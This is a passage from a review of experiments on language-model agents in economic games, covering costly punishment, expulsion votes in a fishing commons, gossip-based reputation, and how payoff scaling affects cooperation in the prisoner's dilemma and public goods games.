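*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same 60 decisions with five models and 54 people. DeepSeek-V3 punished the most, at a high rate for every unequal split and almost regardless of cost. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 punished unfair splits and accepted fair ones, and they punished the most unequal splits more often than people did. Llama 3 8B also punished often, but its decisions varied less with the split or the cost. Qwen 2.5 7B rarely punished, and the split and the cost made little difference.

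The two papers share two authors as well as the task, so this is not an independent replication. They also disagree about GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues found that the GPT models' average punishment was close to the human level and that their response to the conditions was the most human-like, whereas Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 punished far more than people and reacted to cost in the wrong direction. The papers used different personality profiles in their prompts and different human samples. Either difference could have contributed to the disagreement, so it is risky to treat a punishment rate as a fixed property of a model.

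Zhou and colleagues also studied unfairness that the models could not punish. They told copies of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 that a policy treated people unequally, and asked how willing they were to help, donate, volunteer and so on. When others received recognition for the same contribution and the models did not, the models' average willingness fell by 25 to 32 per cent. When some carried a heavier burden for the same task, average willingness fell by 19 to 23 per cent.

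The effect also spread through a network of 104 copies of GPT-4o, where copies could see some of their neighbours' choices. Zhou and colleagues imposed the unequal burden on a fifth of the copies. By the tenth of 30 rounds, most copies reported more unfairness than before, including many that the policy had not affected, and willingness to help fell across the network. These are ratings on a seven-point scale rather than payments, so they don't show what a model would give up. They do suggest that a model may respond to unfairness by withdrawing its own help instead of paying to punish.

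### When the model is the victim

In Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, models faced a similar choice both as victims and as bystanders. As a victim, the model has given 50 points to a partner, who received double that amount and gave nothing back. As a bystander, it learns that participant B took points from participant C, so that B gained 30 and C lost 50. In both cases it can pay 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. The table shows how often three models without built-in reasoning did so in 100 trials each:

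| Model | As the victim | As a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |

The reasoning models in these families punished less as victims, though DeepSeek-R1 punished more than DeepSeek-V3 as a bystander.

Either of two differences between the cases could explain GPT-4o's apparent unselfish concern for others, by making punishment seem more fitting in the bystander's case. The first is that one partner failed to give, while the other took. The second is that the penalty removes exactly what B gained in the bystander case, whereas the victim's partner gained 100 points and keeps most of them after a 30-point penalty.

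Gemini's perfect score is weaker evidence that it will pay to punish unfairness, because a preference for the first option could produce nearly the same results. In the prompts that Li and Shirado print, the punishing choice is always Option A, and in their cooperation games Option A is always the cooperative choice. Gemini 2.0 Flash also picked Option A in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas and in all 100 public goods games. A preference for the first option doesn't explain the other two models' results, since GPT-4o mostly rejected Option A as a victim and DeepSeek-V3 chose it in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

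A model's willingness to punish is not a good guide to how cooperative it is. DeepSeek-V3 almost always paid to punish uncooperative behaviour, but it rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and contributed in only 23 of 100 public goods games. When it could simply share 100 points with a partner, it gave away about 49 on average.

### Groups that write their own rules

A model that punishes when a prompt offers the option might not propose punishment when it has to design the rules. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) tested this with six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The copies played a public goods game, a trading game or a resource-gathering game on a grid. Every ten rounds, the program eliminated the worst-performing player.

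Some groups started without rules and wrote their own. Every ten rounds, each player could propose up to two changes, and the group decided on them by majority vote without discussion. Other groups received rules from an evolutionary search, in which the same model wrote many candidate sets of rules, a program tested them in full games, and the model revised the highest-scoring sets. A third set of groups played without rules.

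According to Niranjani and colleagues, none of the 30 deliberating groups proposed that players pay to punish one another. They classified the final rules of 29 groups as including penalties run by an administrator. The evolutionary search produced three short rules for the public goods game: contribute all ten tokens, announce that you will, and spend one token punishing a player who gave less.

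The deliberated rules read more like workplace policy. One public goods group required each player to contribute between 1 and 10 per cent of their wealth, with any shortfall deducted automatically. Trading groups invented warnings and performance improvement plans. But the program had no administrator to enforce these penalties. Players only read the rules and decided whether to follow them.

Twenty-nine groups adopted penalties for their members, which doesn't fit well with Niranjani and colleagues' suggestion that a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its own members. The groups didn't require players to pay for punishment themselves. With a real administrator, this could have been a sensible choice, since nobody could save money by leaving the punishing to others. Official rules also worked well in the study by Zhou and colleagues, where prompts about an institution's rules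 or penalties raised the models' stated willingness to help more consistently than moral appeals, rewards or comparisons with others.

The count of zero in 30 is also less striking because only the ten public goods groups had the standard punishment option, which was to spend up to three tokens and take three from the target for each one spent. Another ten groups played the trading game, which has no punishment move, and ten played the grid game, where the closest equivalents are attacking and stealing. The public goods game prompt described the punishment option, but the prompt that asked for new rules didn't list the available moves. The evolutionary search had more of a hint than the deliberating players, because its instructions listed the moves and its criteria for judging candidates included whether punishment was "strategic rather than wasteful".

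In the public goods game, groups with the evolved rules scored 0.472 on a measure that combines wealth, survival and conflict, compared with 0.376 for deliberating groups and 0.336 for groups without rules. Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to punishment. But the first evolved rule requires every player to contribute everything, and they report no test of the rules without the punishment clause, so the first rule could explain most of the advantage.

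Some players may have punished without any rule. The appendix defines conflict in the public goods game as the share of tokens spent on punishment and lists it as zero in every run, but the overall scores are slightly lower than the listed wealth and survival would give with zero conflict. The scores imply that conflict averaged about 2 per cent in the groups without rules, 1 per cent in the deliberating groups and almost nothing under the evolved rules. If the appendix's definition is right, players who never voted for peer punishment still used it occasionally, and the evolved rules hardly ever had to be enforced. This is only a possible reading, because the main text defines conflict as free-riding instead.

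### Why fine a stranger but not a group member?

The contrast also appears within single models. GPT-4o punished on a stranger's behalf in 98 of 100 trials, but almost never punished in the group games of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 95 of 100 trials but, like GPT-4o, mostly gave rewards in the group games. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B conflict less. It rarely punished unfair strangers, and in Teo's public goods games it punished large contributors more than small ones.

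One possible explanation is that the bystander tests are single decisions and the group games are repeated, but none of these experiments varied repetition while keeping everything else the same. Also, if models punished for future gain, they would be expected to punish more in the repeated games, not less. Fear of revenge probably doesn't explain why they held back in the group games either, because the program reshuffled the players' numbers every round.

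DeepSeek-V3 punished in 90 of 100 trials when it was the victim, so not all models punish only on behalf of others. GPT-4o might, since it punished in only 13 of 100 trials as the victim.

Having to invent the punishment might explain the deliberating groups' results, but it can't explain those of the group games, where the prompt offered punishment as an option and most models still preferred rewards. Researchers could test this explanation directly by asking the same model to write rules with and without a reminder that players can punish, but Niranjani and colleagues did not.

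The emotion ratings are a more direct test of wording. They raised punishment while the payoffs stayed the same, so a prompt that invites a judgement about unfairness does make models more punitive. But models can punish without seeing the word "punish". Li and Shirado's bystander prompt labels the choices only "Option A" and "Option B", though it does describe B as having taken from C. Teo compared four names for the same sanction, but reports their effect on contributions, not on how much the models punished.

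The choice of responses may matter more than any of these. In the bystander tests, a model can only punish or do nothing. It can't compensate the victim or reward a fair divider, whereas the players in Guzman Piedrahita's games could reward contributors. A model that responds to unfairness more gently when it can would look punitive in the bystander tests and mild in those games. The Donor Game gives this idea some support, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet could respond to a stingy partner by giving less, and it almost never paid to punish. But Gemini 1.5 Flash had the same alternative and still punished far more often. A bystander test with an option to compensate the victim would show whether the models that readily fine strangers still do so when they can respond another way.

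## What happens when models can exclude a member?

Language models exclude others by refusing to help players who have a record of giving nothing. They also propose laws to expel members, though they usually vote those laws down. It is less clear whether the threat of exclusion makes them cooperate more. The best evidence comes from a game in which cooperation rose in all eight models tested when players could warn one another about a stingy partner. The expulsion votes are weaker evidence about cooperation, because the groups were voting because they were short of food or had instructions to remove somebody, not because anyone had cheated.

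### How exclusion differs from a fine

A group can exclude a member by voting to expel it. A player can also refuse to deal with a particular partner, or leave for another one. Players can even be excluded without a formal rule, when their bad reputation spreads and others withhold help. In *Entry or Exit?*, Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) distinguish two ways a free choice of partners might support cooperation, by letting cooperators find each other and by letting them threaten to leave a free-rider.

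A player loses more from expulsion the earlier it happens. In the four-player public goods game, a lone free-rider gains 12 tokens in one round, but if it is then expelled, it loses 12 in every remaining round compared with staying on as a contributor. The total loss is 60 tokens with five rounds left, but only 12 with one round left, which just cancels the gain, and nothing after the last round. A fine of more than 12 tokens deters equally well in every round, including the last, provided somebody will pay to impose it.

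Exclusion also shrinks the group. With a fixed return per token, this doesn't raise the remaining contributors' earnings. But if the whole multiplied pot is split among the remaining members, expelling the free-rider raises each contributor's earnings from 24 to 32.

Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, analysed this kind of pot mathematically and found that exclusion can spread where costly fines cannot. For example, a lone contributor among three free-riders puts in 20 tokens, the pot grows to 32, and it gets back a quarter, or 8 tokens, for a loss of 12. If it expels the other three, it keeps all 32 and gains 12, so it still profits if each expulsion costs less than 4 tokens. Fining the free-riders instead would only add to its loss. Their analysis assumes that players can spot free-riders at little or no cost.

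### What the threat of expulsion does to people

People contribute far more when their group can expel them. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005), groups of 16 students played a public goods game and were told at the start that it would last 15 rounds. Each player received 10 experimental dollars a round, and each dollar contributed returned 0.20 to every member.

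In the version with expulsion, players saw everyone's contributions and could vote to expel anyone after every round except the last. If at least half the group voted against a player, that player moved permanently to a second group with half the income, and each player who had voted for the expulsion paid 0.25.

Without expulsion, contributions fell from 67 per cent of income in round 1 to 8 per cent in round 15. When the same people then played with expulsion, they started at 83 per cent and reached nearly 98 per cent by round 12. Practice doesn't explain the difference, because other groups that played with expulsion from the beginning started at 87 per cent and stayed between 90 and 94 per cent until round 14.

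Part of the effect came from the threat of expulsion alone, since contributions were already higher in round 1, before any vote. Every member expelled was among the lowest contributors. Expulsion cost more in lost contributions than in fees, because most of those expelled had still contributed something, just over 6 dollars on average, which was worth about 1.20 dollars a round to each member who stayed.

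The working-paper version, *Cooperation Under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (2004), reports that contributions dropped sharply in the last round, when the threat was gone. A later experiment, *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, let players vote on expulsion only once, after round 5. In one version, players also voted on punishment after round 10, and this second threat raised contributions in the rounds before that vote.

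### Warning others about a stingy player

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether gossip can sustain cooperation among models instructed to maximise their own long-term earnings. In each round, a donor decides whether to give up some of its earnings so that a partner gains more than the donor loses. No two players meet twice, so the partner can't return the favour. The game has no stated end, and each round counts for 1 per cent less than the one before.

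Without gossip, only the two players learn what the donor did. A donor who gives nothing faces no later consequences, so theory predicts that nobody gives. With gossip, the recipient sends the whole community a message about the donor. The recipient can write anything, even lies, and chooses one of five graded tones, which include praise, neutral comment and criticism. Later donors read the messages before deciding whether to help, so they can all refuse to give to a defector, although they cannot expel it.

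Cooperation can now sustain itself if the weight players give the next round, relative to the present one, is at least the cost of giving divided by its benefit. If a gift costs the giver 1 and is worth 5 to the recipient, players must value the next round at least a fifth as much as the present one. Giving nothing also remains stable, because if everyone else ignores the gossip, no single player gains by heeding it.

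The table shows how often donors gave:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, with five runs each. The three lowest results with gossip are also the least certain, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points. The runs were also short. The reputation score, which counts gifts minus refusals, is −4 for models that never gave, so each player apparently made only four decisions as a donor. The models read about an endless future but did not play through one.

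Zhu and colleagues tested whether the models would withhold help by adding a player that always defected and never sent messages. The others gave to it less and less as reports of its behaviour spread. (In the Donor Game, players run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet likewise gave less to stingy recipients.) In another test, two defectors praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary players still earned more than these two, partly because they checked the gossip against their own experience.

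That is direct evidence that models exclude defectors, but the evidence that exclusion raised cooperation is weaker. Gossip lets donors single out defectors, and it also fills the prompt with praise for giving and criticism of refusing, which could make a model more generous even if refusing carried no risk of losing help. Two further results suggest that this risk matters. Cooperation generally fell when Zhu and colleagues made future rounds count for less, especially in the reasoning models, as expected if players give in order to receive later. Cooperation also dropped sharply when they replaced the messages with a 1 or 0 that had no agreed meaning, which left players no reliable way to tell who deserved help, although it also removed the praise and criticism. A cleaner test would keep the messages but hide whom they describe, so that players read the same judgements and can't use them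 to decide whom to help.

### Choosing whom to play with

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) compared a prisoner's dilemma with and without partner choice. The players were programs much simpler than language models, which started with no strategy and learned by trial and error which moves earned the most. In one version, each program saw every other program's last move and picked a partner. In the other, the programs were paired at random.

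When the programs were paired at random, they learned to defect and never stopped. Partner choice helped defectors at first, because programs learned to pick cooperators and exploit them. Then cooperators began to benefit from being chosen often, and they learned to defect against exploiters. After about 15,000 episodes, most pairs cooperated, and the most common strategy resembled tit-for-tat.

Exclusion was only partial here because a chosen program could not refuse to play. A defector could still pick a partner every round and lost only the extra games that others would have offered it. The result also depends on long training inside the game. A language model has already learned habits from other text and usually plays a few dozen rounds at most, so it might skip the early phase of exploitation or never get past it.

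### Laws that expel members of a hungry group

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let groups of models write their own laws, including laws that expel members. Each group had five copies of the same model, which fished in a shared lake for up to 12 rounds. Each copy needed 7 fish a round, from its catch or its savings, and starved if it fell short. The fish left in the lake doubled after each round, up to the lake's capacity. In the harshest setting, that capacity shrank until the lake could supply only 28 fish a round, enough for four members but not five.

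After fishing, the members talk, and each may propose a law written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, move savings between members, set penalties or remove members. The system first runs each law on a copy of the game and returns faulty ones for repair. Members then see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects before voting. A law that wins a majority runs in every later round until the group repeals it.

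Rehm tested two models from each of four developers: Mistral's Large 3 and Small 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. In the standard games, laws whose preview named someone to be removed made up 16.9 per cent of proposals, but only 1.6 per cent of them passed, compared with 35.4 per cent of limits on catches. In the harshest setting, most of the removal laws would have expelled two or more members at once, and members who would have stayed rarely supported them either.

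One proposal that did pass, in a Claude Sonnet 4.5 group, removed four of the five members, including its author. Three of those four voted for it. The author had described it as a fair lottery, but the code selected members by how long they had been in the group. Of the 40 groups under majority rule in the harshest setting, this group was the only one to reach round 12 without starvation.

It is unclear whether the other groups died because they refused to expel anyone. Rehm tested this by letting one member enact laws without a vote, so that every removal law took effect. Six of 40 groups then avoided starvation instead of one, but the difference could still be chance, and these groups also passed fewer laws overall. All seven groups that first removed someone in the opening three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of six that waited until the second half of the game, though healthier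 groups may simply have acted earlier. A shared reserve of 100 fish saved 11 of 40 groups, ten of them with all five members still present.

The members expelled one another because there was too little food, not to punish free-riding. The results therefore don't show whether models would expel a free-rider, or whether the threat of expulsion would make anyone fish less.

### When the ballot names nobody

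Removal laws passed more often when the removal would come later. The preview then showed nobody leaving, because the condition for removal had not yet been met. To test this directly, Rehm changed only two parts of a real law by Mistral Small 4. When the fish stock falls to a certain level, the original law limits catches and removes any member whose last catch and savings total less than 7 fish. On the test ballots, one member had caught 5 fish and the others 7.

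The first change set the stock level so that the law either removed this member at once, and the preview named it, or would act only if the stock later fell to 10. The second change replaced the removal with a harmless step, raising the same member's catch limit to 7. Each removal law therefore had a matched law that differed only in what happened to the member it selected. The eight models cast 2,382 usable votes on these four laws and on a fifth version described below, with these approval rates:

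| What the law does | At once, member named | Later, nobody named |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the member's catch limit | 60.1% | 63.0% |
| Removes the member | 8.3% | 54.7% |
| Approval lost by removing (points) | 51.9 | 8.3 |

Delaying the removal cut the loss of approval by 84 per cent, from 51.9 to 8.3 percentage points. The effect varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the immediate removal on none of its 60 ballots and the delayed one on all 60, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from none to 20. GPT-5.4 Nano rejected nearly all removals of both kinds.

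The voters had noticed the removal. The summary mentioned it, and so did two-thirds of the reasons they wrote for their votes on the delayed law. When voters saw the law's full code instead of the summary, approval fell to 35.4 per cent for the delayed removal, but to 4.2 per cent for the immediate one.

The 84 per cent combines two changes, since the delayed law also named nobody. The fifth version added a line to the delayed law saying whom it would remove. A follow-up then completed the comparison with an immediate removal that gave only the number of members leaving:

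| Approval of the removal | Member named | Nobody named |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Later | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Delay changed approval more than naming did, by 40 percentage points when nobody was named and 24 when somebody was. For delayed removals, naming another member lowered approval from 56 to 51 per cent, which could be chance, but naming the voter lowered it from 54 to 15 per cent. When nobody was named, voters approved their own removal about as readily as anyone else's. The ballot listed everyone's last catch, so they could have worked out who was at risk, but apparently most did not. So a majority for a law that names nobody is poor evidence that those it threatens accept the risk.

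Some of the effect of delay may be reasonable, since a voter who treated a delayed removal as unlikely was often right. The stock might never fall to 10, and if it did, a different member might by then be short of fish. In the games, groups enacted 66 laws whose preview showed nobody leaving, and only 24 of those were in games that later removed anyone, compared with 28 of the 31 laws that named someone.

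The law also selects the member who caught the least, which is close to the opposite of expelling a free-rider. Another of Rehm's tests is closer to that case. Models voted on a law that immediately removes one named member, and they approved it half the time when that member was someone other than the voter. Approval fell to 22.5 per cent, with declines in all eight models, when the prompt said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, none of which the case had. Approval fell less, to about 40 per cent, when voters were told that the removed member would not survive. Models may therefore be more willing to expel a proven cheat than an innocent member, but the test did not include a cheat.

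### When removal is the task

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), models vote members out because the rules of the game require it. Groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents mix up to five open models: Gemma 4, GPT-OSS 20B, Nemotron 3 Nano, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 4.7 Flash. Each round, every agent names a peer to remove and sends a message to two others. A peer leaves if about two-thirds of the remaining agents name it, and the whole group succeeds once few enough agents remain. Nobody has cheated, and an agent loses nothing by leaving, so the votes show how a group of models picks its targets when it has no good reason to prefer one, not how it punishes.

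The experiment varied only what the agents were told about each other. In some games the prompt gave each agent's model family, in others it gave false families, and in others none. Del Giudice and colleagues clustered the agents by which ones adopted each other's votes, then scored how well the clusters matched the families, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The score was at most 0.08 without labels, between 0.55 and 0.76 with true labels, and nearly as high with false labels. The clusters followed the label in the prompt far more closely than the agent's actual model. Using colour names as labels produced the same split.

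The measure records who agreed with whom but not who was voted out, so it doesn't prove that agents targeted outsiders. But the split made removals harder. Labelled groups of 9 succeeded 11 per cent less often than unlabelled ones, and labelled groups of 12 succeeded 39 per cent less often. With 25 agents, none of the labelled groups finished within 30 rounds, and only 8 of 100 unlabelled groups did. A group that needs two-thirds of its votes to expel a free-rider could have the same problem, since a faction with just over a third of the votes could keep the free-rider in.

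## Does a larger temptation make models betray?

The evidence doesn't settle whether a larger temptation makes models betray, because most of the experiments changed something else. Several multiplied every payoff by the same number, which leaves betrayal as attractive as before. Models still changed their play, and one cooperated in 27 per cent of rounds with the smallest payoffs and 91 per cent with larger ones. In experiments that did change the incentives, most models cooperated more when cooperation was worth more relative to the gain from cheating. But those experiments also raised the reward for cooperating, so they can't show the effect of a larger temptation alone.

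### When does betrayal pay?

Suppose a player faces grim trigger, and after each round the game continues with probability δ (the Greek letter delta). A betrayal earns T once instead of R, a gain of T − R. From then on both players defect, so the betrayer earns P instead of R in every later round and loses R − P each time. A game that continues with probability δ has δ/(1 − δ) further rounds on average, so cooperating is at least as good as betraying if

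(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the patience threshold, the lowest chance of another round at which cooperating earns at least as many points as betraying. With the usual payoffs it is 2/4, or 0.5. At that chance, a player can expect one more round on average, so a player who betrays gains 2 points now and loses 2 points later.

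| T | R | P | S | Gain from one betrayal | Patience threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0.50 |

In the first three rows only T changes, and the threshold rises with it. The last row multiplies the usual payoffs by ten. A player who betrays gains ten times as many points, but also loses ten times as many in each later round of mutual defection, so the threshold stays at 0.5. A player who cares only about points has no reason to treat the second and fourth games differently.

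With the other payoffs fixed, T can be raised only slightly above 5, because from 6 upwards players who take turns exploiting each other earn at least as much as players who cooperate steadily. Affonso's variants raise T alone, but this limit makes a fall in cooperation hard to interpret. T can be lowered further, since any value above R keeps the dilemma.

A player may also have good reason to keep cooperating despite a larger temptation. With a 95 per cent chance of another round, as in one condition used by Singh and colleagues, there are 19 further rounds on average. If T is 5.5, betraying grim trigger gains 2.5 points and loses about 38 later. A model that keeps cooperating there may be taking the temptation into account correctly or not at all. The test is informative only if the chance of another round is close to the threshold below which betrayal pays.

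### Greed and fear

The threshold leaves out S because a player who knows the other will cooperate doesn't risk getting it. A player who is less sure has two reasons to defect, which economists call greed and fear. Greed is T − R, the gain from defecting on a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by defecting when the other also defects. With the usual payoffs, greed is 2 and fear is 1. In the journal version of the experiments by Akata and colleagues, fear is larger than greed, so a model that defects there may be doing so more to protect itself than to exploit the other player.

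Greed and fear both seem to affect whether people cooperate. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026), a theoretical paper that also summarises earlier experiments, reports that Ahn and colleagues proposed an index in 2001 that predicts less cooperation as either greed or fear grows. The index divides each of them by T − S, the difference between the best and worst payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by ten leaves this index unchanged too.

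Hashidate also reports an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in which T was 7, P was 2, S was 1 and only R varied:

| R | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | People who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 23% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 51% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 60% |

People cooperated more as greed fell. But a higher R also makes mutual cooperation worth more to both players, so the results don't show whether people were responding to the smaller temptation or to the better joint outcome. Changing T instead of R would keep the value of mutual cooperation the same.

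Even then, theory doesn't always predict less cooperation. In Hashidate's model, players add a fraction α of the other player's payoff to their own. A player who defects against a cooperator gains T − R, and the other player loses R − S. Players therefore cooperate with a cooperator if α is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 0.67 with the usual payoffs and 0.83 when T is 5.5. A player who cooperates with a defector loses P − S, and the defector gains T − P. Players therefore cooperate with a defector if α is at least (P − S)/(T − P), which falls from 0.25 to 0.22 when T rises to 5.5. So a larger T makes a player who values the other's payoff less willing to cooperate with a cooperator, but slightly more willing to cooperate with a defector, because the defector gains more.

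### The same game with larger or smaller numbers

Two papers by largely the same team multiplied all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by a single number. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese, with multipliers of 0.1, 1 and 10. *More at Stake* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in five languages, with ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. In both, the models knew the game would last ten rounds, so strict backward induction predicts defection in every round, whatever the multiplier.

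Before multiplication, the numbers for one player are:

| | Other player chooses B | Other player chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| You choose B | 2 | 10 |
| You choose A | 0 | 6 |

These numbers are penalties, so lower is better. Option A is defection, because it brings a smaller penalty whatever the other player does, and B is cooperation. A reader who took the numbers for rewards would see A as cooperation and mistake every cooperation rate for a defection rate. In the 2025 paper, Huynh and colleagues call the numbers payoffs and list them as T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, but they also label A as defection and report their results as penalties, which makes sense only if the numbers are penalties. The 2026 paper makes this explicit.

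With the multiplier at 1, greed is 2, fear is 4 and the patience threshold is one third. Greed and fear grow in proportion to the multiplier, but the threshold stays the same.

In the 2025 experiment, models generally defected more when the multiplier was 0.1, and behaved similarly at 1 and 10. GPT-4o became more selfish as the multiplier shrank, Mistral Large tended to do the opposite, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. A January 2026 version of the second paper used the same three models in 1,800 games and concluded that higher stakes make models more cooperative. But the effect was small. The association between the multiplier and the type of strategy that a model's play resembled was 0.065, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation).

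That conclusion looks weaker in the current version, for which Huynh and colleagues collected new games in August and September 2026. Each model played 200 games against a copy of itself at each multiplier. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices at six of the ten multipliers. The last column shows the difference between the highest and lowest percentages across all ten.

| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Difference (points) |
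|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 65.4 | 86.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 9.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 40.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.1 | 64.8 | 63.5 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 57.7 | 7.2 |

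The differences are larger than chance would explain in all six models, but they go in different directions. Grok 4.20, a model from xAI tested here without its reasoning mode, and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more when the numbers were larger. Qwen3 235B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cooperated slightly less. When Huynh and colleagues analysed the first five models together, the multiplier had a clear overall effect, but this effect disappeared when they left out Grok.

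Grok's results also don't rise steadily. Its cooperation rate was 82 per cent at a multiplier of 0.25, 63 per cent at 0.5 and 81 per cent at 1. It fell again at 100 and recovered at 1,000. Both dips appear in all five languages, so they are probably not chance. If Grok became more careful as the stakes grew, its cooperation rate shouldn't dip twice, so it may be reacting to particular numbers and not to how much is at stake. The way models represent numbers is one of four possible explanations that Huynh and colleagues list but can't separate with their experiment. The others are the unchanging parts of the prompt, each developer's training, and a distorted imitation of how people respond to stakes.

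Some models may also have misread the smallest penalties. The prompts described half the players as cooperative and the other half as selfish. At multipliers of 0.01 and 0.1, where no penalty is above 1, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated less when described as cooperative than when described as selfish. From 0.25 upwards, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when described as cooperative, as expected, while the description made little difference to GPT-5.4 Nano.

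A model that mistook penalties for rewards would produce this reversal, because the two options would swap roles. In the 2025 paper, Huynh and colleagues suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku made this mistake in the Vietnamese games with the smallest numbers. If the mistake is common, some apparent betrayal at low stakes is confusion about which option is the betrayal.

At every multiplier, Grok and Qwen cooperated less when told to be cooperative than when told to be selfish. Qwen cooperated in 7 per cent of rounds when told to be cooperative and in 80 per cent when told to be selfish. The prompt tells the story of two prisoners, and Huynh and colleagues suggest that these models took "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the interrogators. The Arabic and Chinese prompts are also inconsistent, because they describe penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. That can't explain Grok's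 rise from 14 per cent at the smallest multiplier to 100 per cent at the largest, which occurred in English, where the wording is consistent.

So a change in cooperation after a change in payoffs doesn't by itself show that a model responds to temptation. GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation rate moved by 24 points when the temptation stayed the same, about as much as people's cooperation changed in the experiment by Charness and colleagues when R went from 3 to 5.

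### Changing what a contribution returns

In a public goods game, changing the number that multiplies the pot does alter the incentives. Huynh and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a model play ten rounds, and told them the number of rounds in advance. In each round, a player either paid 10 tokens into the pot or kept them, and the program multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 before splitting it three ways.

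At a multiplier of 1.1, a player who contributes 10 tokens gets 3.7 back, so free-riding saves 6.3. At 2.9, the player gets 9.7 back and free-riding saves only 0.3. The table compares these games with a prisoner's dilemma, where R is each player's net gain when all three contribute, T is the gain of a lone free-rider, and P is the gain when nobody contributes, which is 0.

| Multiplier | R | T | Gain from free-riding | Patience threshold |
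|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 0.86 |
| 2.0 | 10 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 0.25 |
| 2.9 | 19 | 19.3 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

The payoff T more than doubles from the first row to the last, while the temptation almost vanishes. What counts is how far T exceeds R, and how that compares with what a player stands to lose. (The thresholds assume that one free-rider ends all contributions for good and that no round is known to be the last, so they only indicate how strongly each game favours cooperation.)

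GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large all contributed more often as the multiplier rose, in both English and Vietnamese. This matches theory and is what a player sensitive to incentives would do. But each condition had only six to ten runs, and raising the multiplier changes two things at once, making free-riding less profitable and increasing what full cooperation is worth to each player from 1 token a round to 19.

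Instructions seem to have mattered more than either. Players told to be selfish contributed at most about 2 per cent of the time. So even at a multiplier of 2.9, most of them must have refused to contribute, although contributing would have lost them a third of a token and given each other player almost ten. Players told to be cooperative probably accounted for most of the response to the multiplier.

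### A larger T that brought more cooperation

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of change on the same models. They used a single-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a percentage for how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own. When they didn't mention similarity, all the newer models they tested defected essentially every time.

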